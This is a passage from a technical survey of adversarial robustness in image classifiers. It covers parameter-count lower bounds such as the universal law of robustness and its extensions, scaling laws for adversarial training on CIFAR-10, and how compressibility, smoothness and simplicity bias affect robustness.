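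Distances between images also suggest that an accurate and robust classifier exists. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these distances in four datasets and found that images with different labels lie much further apart than the usual perturbation budgets. If the separation also holds for images outside the datasets, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest image would be both accurate and robust. But this classifier needs a representation of where all the images of each class lie, and separation does not guarantee that a compact one exists. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some well-separated classes, even ones that a linear rule can tell apart, the size of a robust network must grow exponentially with the input dimension.

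## How many parameters does a robust model need in theory?

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a smooth function needs about nd parameters to memorize n noisy labels, where d is the number of input values per image. Without smoothness, about n parameters are enough. Later papers relax the assumptions, replace smoothness with other measures of robustness, or study robustness on new images instead of training images. Their answers range from √n parameters to a number exponential in d.

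### The universal law of robustness

Each image x has a label y between −1 and 1, and the model is a function f that outputs a number. The labels are noisy, and the noise level σ² is the average variance left in y once x is known. The best possible predictor would therefore have an average squared training error of about σ². To bring the error down to σ² − δ, for some δ > 0, f has to fit part of the noise.

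The theorem applies to a whole class of functions with p parameters. With high probability over the training data, every function in the class that reaches a training error of σ² − δ satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ C · (δ/σ) · √(nd/p),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. A model with p = n therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Only at about p = nd does the bound fall to order 1. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and a small change in them must have a limited effect on the output.

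The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, a property of the distribution of images. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)).

Examples of such distributions are a Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate and the uniform distribution on a sphere of diameter 1. Under any such distribution, a smooth function has nearly the same output on nearly all inputs. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, the output differs from its mean by 1 or more with probability at most 2e⁻¹⁵³⁶.

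The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1, and f has to match them exactly.

1. Fix a function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data, and suppose that its mean is zero or less. To output 1, it must differ from its mean by at least 1, which happens with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). If the mean is positive, the same limit applies to the output −1.
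2. About half of the labels have the value that f rarely outputs. The images are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and f fits all n labels with probability of about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.
3. For N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large, or exp(ln N − nd/L²). This step is called a union bound.
4. A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, but a finite grid, or net, of them approximates all the others. With p parameters, ln N is about p times a logarithmic factor. If p is much smaller than nd/L², almost certainly no function in the class fits, and rearranging this gives the law.

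When labels are only partly random, Bubeck and Sellke show that any function with an error δ below the noise level must correlate with the noise. Isoperimetry makes this correlation just as unlikely.

No proof could improve the rate by much, because a simple construction nearly achieves it. The construction places a smooth bump around each training image, with a height equal to the image's label, that falls to zero at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so each bump is zero at the other training images. The sum of the bumps fits every label, has a Lipschitz constant of order 1, and takes n(d + 1) numbers to specify.

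### Paying to memorize mistakes

If all images come from a single isoperimetric distribution, a smooth function is nearly constant across them. It therefore can't classify them by outputting 1 on half of the images and −1 on the other half, however many parameters it has.

The theorem also covers mixtures of such clouds, which describe images better. If cats form one cloud and dogs another, on opposite sides of a plane, a linear function with d weights can separate them smoothly. A function needs nd parameters only to also reproduce the wrong labels inside each cloud without becoming steep.

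Bubeck and Sellke point out that training can avoid this tradeoff by stopping once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped. They also explain that the theorem needs noise because, without it, a small class of functions could contain a smooth one that is perfectly accurate. The law explains why a network trained to zero error on partly mislabelled images must be large to be smooth, but it does not show that classifying images robustly takes many parameters.

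Compression doesn't remove the need for many parameters. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound, up to a logarithmic factor. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, also reduces the number needed by only a logarithmic factor.

### The count for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, so nd is 153.6 million. This figure does not establish the minimum size of a robust CIFAR-10 classifier.

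Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. In a two-class task with labels of 1 and −1, flipping 3.3% of them at random gives σ² ≈ 0.13. A perfect fit then has δ = σ², so accounting for label noise lowers the number of parameters needed for a Lipschitz constant of 1 to σ²nd, or about 20 million if C is 1.

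The dimension is even less certain. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so images probably lie near a surface with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller effective dimension. An effective dimension of 20 would reduce nd to one million. That would be consistent with Wu and colleagues' observation that a model with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, but nobody has measured the relevant dimension. The spread of the data also matters, since a sphere of radius r behaves as if it had d/r² dimensions.

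For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels in each image, and conclude that a robust model needs at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call this reasoning highly speculative. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks.

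The constants are the biggest obstacle. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version with every constant written out:

Lip(f) > (δ/512) · √(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is p times a logarithm of at least 3.9, plus a small term for the probability of failure. Take the most favourable case for CIFAR-10, with purely random labels, δ = 1 and c = 1. The bound then exceeds 1 only when Q is below 586, which means fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter made no attempt to optimize the constants, so the true threshold could be far higher. As proved, though, the law rules out no network that anyone would use on CIFAR-10. It is better evidence for how size and smoothness scale than for any particular number of parameters.

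### Weaker assumptions

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues drop that assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm, including the ℓ∞ norm used in most CIFAR-10 experiments. Without isoperimetry, d disappears from the exponent in step 1 of the proof, and the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to order √(n/p).

They conclude that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. This is only a possibility, because a weaker lower bound doesn't show that smaller models succeed. The bound holds for all bounded distributions, including those where the true requirement is nd.

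The paper's second bound does not depend on the number of parameters p. Any function that fits n images in d dimensions below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). As more images fill the same space, near neighbours get conflicting noisy labels, and any function that fits both must be steep between them. This effect requires a number of images exponential in d. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is too weak to matter in practice unless the effective dimension is very small.

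Peter keeps the factor of d and relaxes other assumptions:

- In a mixture of clouds that are concentrated to different degrees, the average of their isoperimetry constants replaces the worst one. The mixture must be balanced enough in the sample.
- A classifier with K outputs, one for each class, obeys the same law if the Lipschitz constants of the outputs are combined as a root sum of squares. The bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant loses a factor of √K, unless the noise is independent of the image.
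- The images may depend on one another, as long as each depends only on the one before it and the dependence fades fast enough.
- The probability of a large deviation may fall exponentially with t, instead of with t² as isoperimetry requires. This covers many log-concave distributions, a family that includes uniform distributions on convex shapes, at the cost of a factor logarithmic in d inside c.

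The last extension applies only when Q is at most 61n, which for CIFAR-10 means fewer than about 800,000 parameters. It shows that models this small must be steep in high dimensions, but it can't show that smoothness requires nd parameters. Peter proves that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A Lipschitz constant is an imperfect measure of a classifier's robustness, since rescaling the score changes the constant but not the decisions. A classifier that outputs only labels has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the decision boundary. The constant also depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so one steep spot far from any real image can make it large.

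von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance to the decision boundary instead. The class stability S(f) is the expected ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest input that f labels differently. Their main theorem bounds how well a class of stable classifiers can fit random labels, and a law of robustness for classifiers follows from it. For a finite class, let p be the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers, with p ≥ n. (A network with 32-bit weights contributes at most about 22 per weight.) Suppose that even the best classifier in the class makes errors on at least a share δ of new images. If n is large enough, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is at least δ below that best possible error satisfies

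S(f) < max{ (3K/δ) · √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) · ln(6K/δ)) },

where K is an unspecified constant. With p close to n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d. The bound permits a distance of order 1 only when p reaches about nd, as in the original law.

This result is more closely related to robust accuracy than a Lipschitz bound is. If a classifier withstands every ℓ2 perturbation shorter than ε on a share A of images, those images lie at least ε from the boundary, so S(f) is at least εA. Robust accuracy is therefore at most S(f)/ε, and an upper limit on S(f) also limits robust accuracy. But a large S(f) does not guarantee high robust accuracy, because S(f) is an average. If half the images lie at distance 2 from the boundary and half lie almost on it, S(f) is about 1, yet a tiny perturbation can flip half the predictions.

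Here too, if the data form a single cloud and a classifier gives both labels often, isoperimetry keeps the stability S(f) at order 1/√d regardless of model size. High stability on balanced classes therefore requires a mixture of clouds, which von Berg and colleagues say their framework can accommodate.

For infinite classes, such as networks with real-valued weights, the relevant quantity is the size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, averaged over images. This is the ratio M/L from the discussion of margins, and the same trade-off between n, d and p holds for it.

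### Memorizing with a safety zone

Another approach ignores slopes and requires only that the label stay constant near each training image. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study how many parameters a ReLU network needs to meet this requirement on any dataset of N points. Let s be half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels, and let ε be the ℓ2 perturbation budget. The robustness ratio is ρ = ε/s. At ρ = 0, the network only has to fit the points themselves. As ρ approaches 1, the balls of radius ε around the closest points with different labels almost touch.

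The table gives their bounds for N > d, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The thresholds in brackets are for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Parameters that are necessary | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) (0.00000007) | √N + d | √N + d |
| from there up to 1/(5√d) (0.0036) | √N + d | N·d^(1/4)·√ρ + d, with a small error |
| above 1/(5√d) | ρ²d² + d + √N · min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d} | N·d²·ρ⁴ |

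The bounds match in the first row, where robustness requires no extra parameters, but that row covers only budgets less than a ten-millionth of s. For CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.5, about 2.4 million parameters are necessary and about 29 billion are sufficient, more than 10,000 times as many.

The ρ²d² term has a short proof. The training set contains d points with one label, each with a different coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, and the origin with the other label. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix with m rows, so moving the input in a direction that the matrix maps to zero doesn't change the layer's output. Those directions form a space of at least d − m dimensions, which comes within √(m/d) of at least one of the d points. If √(m/d) is less than ρ, the adversary can move that point and the origin so that the first layer gives the same output for both. A robust network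 therefore needs at least ρ²d units in its first layer, each with d weights, for a total of at least ρ²d² weights.

For CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.5, the bound is 768 units. Converting this to a bound on parameters assumes that each connection has its own weight, but most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. A layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels has fewer than 2,000 parameters but produces 65,536 outputs from a CIFAR-10 image. The bound on units is therefore more relevant to image classifiers than the bound on parameters.

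The upper bounds come from projecting the images onto m random directions. The projection shrinks the distances between points to about √(m/d) of their original length, but the protected balls keep their radius. To keep balls with different labels apart, m has to grow in proportion to ρ²d. This matches, up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound on the width of the first layer when N > d, so the remaining gap between the bounds is in the total number of parameters.

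Kim and colleagues measure the "small error" in the second row as the share of each ball that the network misclassifies, so it is a noise-robust loss, not an adversarial one. They show that the same number of parameters gives perfect protection if the network can also use units whose output can jump from one value to another, unlike that of ReLU units.

These numbers are consistent with the universal law, even where they fall below nd, because the law concerns networks whose slope is bounded everywhere. A network that only has to be robust within balls around its training images can be arbitrarily steep between them.

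### From training images to new ones

The bump construction shows that a function can fit the training data smoothly and still fail on new points. It matches every training label, has a small Lipschitz constant and uses about nd parameters. But a new random point on the sphere almost always lies at a distance of more than 1 from every training point, where all the bumps are zero, so the function outputs zero and does no better than guessing.

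Li and colleagues proved that some well-separated classes require a network of exponential size, but only for robustness on new images. A ReLU network with somewhat more parameters than the data requires can reach high robust accuracy on the training set, but a constant gap in robust accuracy remains on new images. A counting argument makes this difference plausible. Exponentially many separated balls fit into a d-dimensional space, and a worst-case task can label them in any pattern. The training set involves only n of the balls, but a classifier that is robust on new images must correctly label nearly all of them.

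The result concerns the hardest tasks of this kind, and photographs may be much easier. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, a size of exp(O(k)) is enough, where O(k) means at most some constant times k. With k = 20, raising that constant from 1 to 2 raises the size from about 500 million to about 2 × 10¹⁷. This exponential gap concerns the size of the network, while Nakkiran's concerns running time.

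Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between their law and robust generalization as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step on this problem, using squared loss. If a function has training loss R and Lipschitz constant L, an adversary with budget ε can raise the training loss to at most (√R + Lε)². On new images, the loss can't fall below the noise level σ², with or without an attack. So a smooth function that memorizes noise looks robust on the training images but does worse on new ones. With σ² = 0.13, R = 0 and Lε = 0.1, the attacked training loss is at most 0.01, while the loss on new images is at least 0.13.

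Noisy labels alone cause this guaranteed gap, which exists even when ε is zero. The gap shows that smoothness and a good training fit don't ensure robust generalization, but it isn't evidence that attacks make generalization harder.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L from the gap. Their general bound is n^(1/d), the same as that of Wu and colleagues. For functions with low attacked loss, they derive another bound that depends on ε and stops growing with n when ε is fixed. The n^(1/d) bound still applies to those functions, so the difference probably comes from the method of proof. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, which enters only under further assumptions such as isoperimetry.

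Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli on two simplified kinds of network. In the random features model, training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the others random, and the model is not robust at any size. In the neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a network by its response to small changes in the weights, some versions become robust once the number of parameters, p, reaches about nd.

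## Do larger or more complex image classifiers turn out more robust?

Larger networks are usually more robust when researchers train them adversarially, as long as the training data and computing time grow too. The experiments give good evidence that size helps and clear evidence that size alone does not make a network robust. They give limited evidence that robustness requires a larger network, which would mean that no small network could do as well, however it was trained.

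Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unmodified images. They reasoned that a robust classifier's decision boundary can be more complicated than a standard one's, because it must separate the images and also stay out of the region of allowed perturbations around each image.

In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the best adversarially trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks tested. When the attacker couldn't see the network and had to reuse perturbations made for another one, accuracy was above 95% and 64%. Larger networks and networks trained on stronger attacks resisted these transferred attacks better. Such experiments show that larger networks did better under particular training procedures, but small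 robust networks may still exist that training failed to find.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported a record robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, again with an ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Their network had 366 million parameters and a standard accuracy of 93.68%. Size explains only part of the 28-point gain since 2017, because the network also trained on 500 million examples, mostly synthetic, which is 10,000 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set. The test was also harder, because it used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD.

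### A scaling law for robustness

To separate the effects of network size and training data, Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs. They trained eight networks of the same basic design, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic images. With few exceptions, each run used each image once. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. The FIDs of their image generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

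For perfect synthetic data, they fitted the loss as

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L combines the losses on clean and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but 0.48 remains however large both become. The exponents are small, so progress is slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

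Imperfect images raise the constant and reduce the benefit of adding more of them. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted an alternative formula in which poor image quality limits that benefit more strictly. The table shows the accuracies both formulas give for images from their best generator, with losses converted to accuracies using their fitted line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L. These accuracies are approximate and are for a 40-step PGD attack, which typically gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack.

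| Parameters | Training images | Robust accuracy, main formula | Robust accuracy, alternative formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 71% | 70% |
| unlimited | 100 million | 76% | 75% |
| 316 million | unlimited | 79% | 75% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 84% | 79% |

Both formulas predict that a larger network would help. They differ on whether unlimited data would help more than unlimited size, which is a reason to distrust extrapolations this far beyond the experiments.

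The runs also give some evidence that robustness can require a larger network, and that more data can't make up for too few parameters indefinitely. Small networks trained on many high-quality images did worse than the formulas predict, so Bartoldson and colleagues left those runs out of the fits.

### When a smaller network wins

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image takes about nine times as much computation per training step as standard training. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network has to train on fewer images, and past some size this reduces robustness more than the added parameters increase it.

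Under the main formula, parameters and images should increase at about the same rate when the data is high quality, so 100 times as much computation should be used for roughly ten times as many of each. Under a separate fit for the poorest images, most of the additional computation should go toward a larger network, since more bad data helps little.

By this standard, the previous record holder, which Wang and colleagues trained in 2023, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. It had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%.

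A network half the optimal size is predicted to reach the same loss with only about 10% more computation, by training on more images. A claim that robustness requires a certain number of parameters should therefore state how much data and computing time the smaller network had.

### Why the predicted ceiling is 90%

Even with perfect synthetic images and no limit on size, the main formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, and the alternative formula at about 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with unlimited CIFAR-10 data would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

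They suspected that the last 10% was unattainable because some perturbations change what the image shows. Three team members then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. Assuming they would have recognized every image the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The study classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the object had become unrecognizable or looked like something else. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

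The examples show that an ε of 8 can sometimes change an image's apparent class. But the match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The three people mislabelled more than a tenth of these images before any attack, so perturbations don't account for all their errors. The attack targeted the network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often. The revised score also favours the network, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among those it had misclassified.

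### More data at a fixed size

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* avoids the problem of weak attacks by measuring certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Its main networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a large enough margin provides the proof. The budget is an ℓ2 norm of 36/255, or about 0.14, so the results can't be compared with the ℓ∞ accuracies above.

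The researchers trained these networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and held total computation constant by repeating the smaller subsets more often. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

The steady gain per doubling may occur because each prediction depends mainly on the few nearest training images. The chance that the nth image added to the training set is among them is then proportional to 1/n, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 images adds about as many useful new neighbours as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

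Network capacity was not the limit at this scale. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images with a perturbation budget of 1, seven times the usual one, but did much worse on test images. When the researchers trained networks of fixed size with as many as a million extra generated images, the gains eventually shrank. The lower quality of these images may explain part of this, but the shrinking gains also fit the scaling law, in which adding data or parameters eventually helps less if the other stays fixed.

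The same experiments show why size alone is not enough. With one version of the training loss, an architecture reached 93.2% standard accuracy and 0% certified robust accuracy. With another version, the same architecture reached 76.8% and 61.7%. (A certified accuracy of zero means that the method could prove nothing, not that an attack would fool the network on every image.)

### Making a network compressible

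A network can have many parameters and still behave almost like a much smaller one. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) varied this property, compressibility, directly in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They took a list of numbers describing a layer, kept the k largest, set the others to zero, and measured what share of the list's total size was lost. A layer is compressible if that share is small.

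For neuron compressibility, the list contains the total absolute weight entering each neuron, so in a compressible layer a few neurons receive most of the weight. For spectral compressibility, the list contains the layer's singular values, the factors by which the layer stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions.

Suppose one layer has singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has (2, 0, 0, 0). Their weights have the same overall size, measured as the root of the sum of squares, which is 2 for both. The second layer is perfectly compressible because it has only one nonzero singular value, but it stretches that one direction twice as much as the first layer stretches any, and an adversary can aim a perturbation along it. With 400 directions instead of four, the same concentration makes the strongest stretch 20 times as large as in a layer with equal singular values.

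For a layer with weight matrix W, h neurons and h inputs, Barsbey and colleagues proved that

largest singular value ≤ ((1 − η)/(1 − b)) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of the weights, η is the share lost by keeping only k singular values, and b measures how unequal the kept ones are. A more compressible layer needs a smaller k for the same loss, which raises the limit. This is only an upper bound, so it permits steep directions without proving that a trained network has them.

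Experiments are better evidence that spectral compressibility makes networks less robust. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST, fixed the overall size of that layer's weights, and added a penalty that made the layer spectrally compressible. As they strengthened the penalty, robust accuracy fell sharply, and the adversarial perturbations lined up more closely with the directions that the layer stretched most. Robust accuracy also fell with compressibility in larger networks on CIFAR-10, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Adversarial training raised robustness but did not remove the effect.

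So less compressible networks were more robust, but for a different reason than in Nakkiran's constructions, where a simple classifier can't represent any robust solution. Concentrating the weights makes a network too sensitive in a few directions, and part of this damage is avoidable. Barsbey and colleagues made the largest filters more equal in size without making the network less compressible. They also changed how they divided pruning, the deletion of the least important filters, among layers. Together these steps improved robust accuracy after pruning.

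The compressible network never matched the robustness of the unpruned ordinary network, but under heavy pruning it kept much more of its accuracy than the ordinary network did. It may therefore be the better choice when only a small network will fit. Barsbey and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results on sparsity, including one that found moderate sparsity helped robustness and too much hurt it.

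### Making a network smoother

A model's complexity can change while its number of parameters stays almost the same. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, fine-tuned CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. In two ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, they replaced each ReLU with a version whose smoothness depends on a number β. At β = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU, and lower values round off its corner. In a vision transformer, they multiplied the scale of the normalization layers by a number γ, with higher values meant to make the model more complex.

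To measure a model's simplicity, they take two images from different classes and gradually blend the low-frequency waves of one into the other. They add up the changes in the model's score, relative to the size of the change in the image. They then repeat this with the high-frequency waves and divide the low-frequency result by the high-frequency one. A model with a higher ratio counts as simpler.

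This ratio measures a model's reliance on spatial frequencies in the image, not the frequency of the function the model computes, so a model that is simple by this measure could still be a complicated function of coarse shapes.

Chang and colleagues then attacked the models. The table compares PGD (ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on a 0–1 scale) with Pixle, which rearranges pixels guided only by the model's output scores.

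| Model | Setting | Low/high ratio | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | β = 1.0 | 1.59 | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50 | β = 0.9 | 2.01 | 40.7% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50 | β = 0.7 | 2.39 | 26.6% | 3.6% |
| ResNet-101 | β = 1.0 | 0.57 | 33.9% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-101 | β = 0.9 | 0.64 | 35.5% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-101 | β = 0.8 | 0.58 | 22.4% | 18.1% |
| Vision transformer | γ = 1.5 | 2.64 | 32.5% | 90.6% |
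| Vision transformer | γ = 1.0 | 3.18 | 21.7% | 92.6% |
| Vision transformer | γ = 0.9 | 3.31 | 17.3% | 90.6% |

The more complex versions of each model generally resisted PGD better, although ResNet-101 did best with slight smoothing. Under Pixle, each model did best below its maximum complexity, though the differences were small for the transformer.

The ratio is a poor guide to robustness. ResNet-101 has nearly the same ratio at β = 1.0 and β = 0.8, yet its accuracy under PGD differs by more than 11 points. Chang and colleagues suggest that numerical instability may have distorted the ratio at 0.8. At β = 1.0, ResNet-101 is also more complex than ResNet-50 by this measure but less robust to PGD.

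A bigger concern is that the attacks may have been too weak. An accuracy of 41% without adversarial training is suspiciously high, since Tsipras and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network had no robust accuracy at almost the same budget. A well-tuned iterative attack should also reduce accuracy at least as much as a single step, but the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps, left ResNet-50 with 88.3% accuracy, while a single full FGSM step left it with 53.9%.

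Smoothing may also have made gradient attacks more effective, because it gives them more reliable slopes to follow. Perturbations computed with PGD on the smoothed ResNet-50 (β = 0.7) lowered ResNet-101's accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 55.3% for perturbations from the unsmoothed one. The difference is small, but it suggests that part of the apparent benefit of complexity came from attacks that worked less well on complex models.

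### Giving a network fewer classes

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers with fewer output classes are more robust. They call these classifiers "simple", but the networks in their main comparison all had the same ResNet-18 design, so the result doesn't show whether a smaller network would be more robust.

Qian and colleagues picked one CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs, and adversarially trained networks that differed only in how finely they labelled everything else. The simplest network distinguished dogs from non-dogs, and the most complex one used all ten labels. Comparing these directly would be unfair, because a network with ten labels has more boundaries for an attacker to cross. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction from dog to non-dog or the reverse.

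Across 20 random orderings of the classes, robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Cutting the labels from ten to six made little difference, but cutting them to four or two helped significantly. With standard training and no attack, more labels slightly improved accuracy on the same dog-or-not question. In this setting, detailed labels seem to hurt robust training even though they help standard training.

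Qian and colleagues trained ten two-class networks and combined them into a ten-class classifier that picks the class whose network gives the highest score. With ResNet-18, this raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.2% to 44.4% for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and from 61.5% to 63.5% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They designed attacks for the combined classifier and reported results for the strongest, but they did not use AutoAttack, and a stronger attack could erase gains this small. They attribute the gains to the ten networks having nearly unrelated weaknesses, so a perturbation that fools one rarely fools another.

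The combined classifier uses simpler labels but has about ten times as many parameters, so its advantage could come from size. Qian and colleagues argue against this by citing ResNet-50, which has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 and trained for nearly twice as many passes over the data. Its robust accuracy was 43.9% under the ℓ∞ attack and 61.2% under the ℓ2 attack, almost the same as ResNet-18's. This shows again that size alone is not enough, but it doesn't settle what helped the combined classifier, because a deeper network may use extra parameters differently from ten separate networks. A better control would be ten independently trained ten-class networks that vote.

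## Does ordinary training favour simple features that are easy to disturb?

When a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label in constructed data, standard training tends to produce a network that relies on the simple one, even if a network that used both would be harder to attack. Experiments on photographs show that networks learn predictive patterns that tiny perturbations can erase, but there is much less evidence that networks learn these patterns because the patterns are simple.

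Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It concerns which classifiers training finds, whereas Nakkiran's proposal concerns which robust classifiers exist. In Construction 2, every robust classifier is slow, so no training method could make a fast classifier robust. If simplicity bias is the problem, a robust network of the same size may exist, but training fails to find it. The two problems can occur together, since the fragile feature in Construction 2 is the kind that training with a simplicity bias would pick up.

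### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with several features that each predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Their "linear" feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. The values of a "5-slab" feature fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so the boundary needs four pieces.

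One dataset has a linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and each of these 50 features predicts the label perfectly. In another, each image is a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. The digit counts as the simple feature only by analogy, because nobody counted the linear pieces needed to separate the classes using the digit or the photograph.

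To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear feature lowered this measure to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the network's scores. On the stacked images, four standard architectures used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photograph alone.

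The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the linear feature was removed. They used the linear feature even when it could predict only 95% of labels and each 7-slab feature could predict all of them, and reached about 95% accuracy on test data.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many coordinates of pure noise. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the test error is already tiny, and the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, where d is the number of input coordinates.

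### Is the simple feature the fragile one?

Shah and colleagues argue that simplicity bias causes adversarial vulnerability. A classifier that combines all d features can withstand ℓ2 perturbations of order √d, because the adversary has to disturb many features at once. If the network uses only one feature, a perturbation whose length doesn't grow with d is enough to fool it. Their attacks used more than 99% of the ℓ2 budget on the simple feature, and networks with different architectures were vulnerable to essentially the same perturbation.

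The linear feature is no more fragile than a slab feature. Its values range from 0.1 to 1 in size, so on average they lie 0.55 from the boundary. The bands of a 5-slab feature are 0.24 wide with gaps of 0.2, so values in the inner bands are never more than 0.22 from a boundary. The networks are fragile because they use one feature when fifty are available. Using more features would help less if the adversary could change every feature by the full budget, as in Construction 1, where adding pixels made the classifier easier to attack.

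Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, did not solve the problem. On a dataset with a noisy linear feature and reliable slab features, every network relied on the linear one, so they all made the same mistakes and accuracy stayed at 75% even with ten networks. When all the features were equally simple, different networks relied on different features, and combining the networks helped.

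Adversarial training helped, but it didn't make networks use the complex features. One test used ten simple (5-slab) features and ten complex (7-slab) features. The complex features had three times the margin, so in this test the simple ones were more fragile. A classifier using all twenty could withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.62, and one using only the simple features could withstand 0.30. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand 0.25 by combining simple features. When trained against perturbations of 0.3 or more, they did no better than guessing, although they were large enough to represent the best classifier. Networks with 200 units per layer failed at 0.2, so extra width made training easier even where it wasn't needed to represent a solution.

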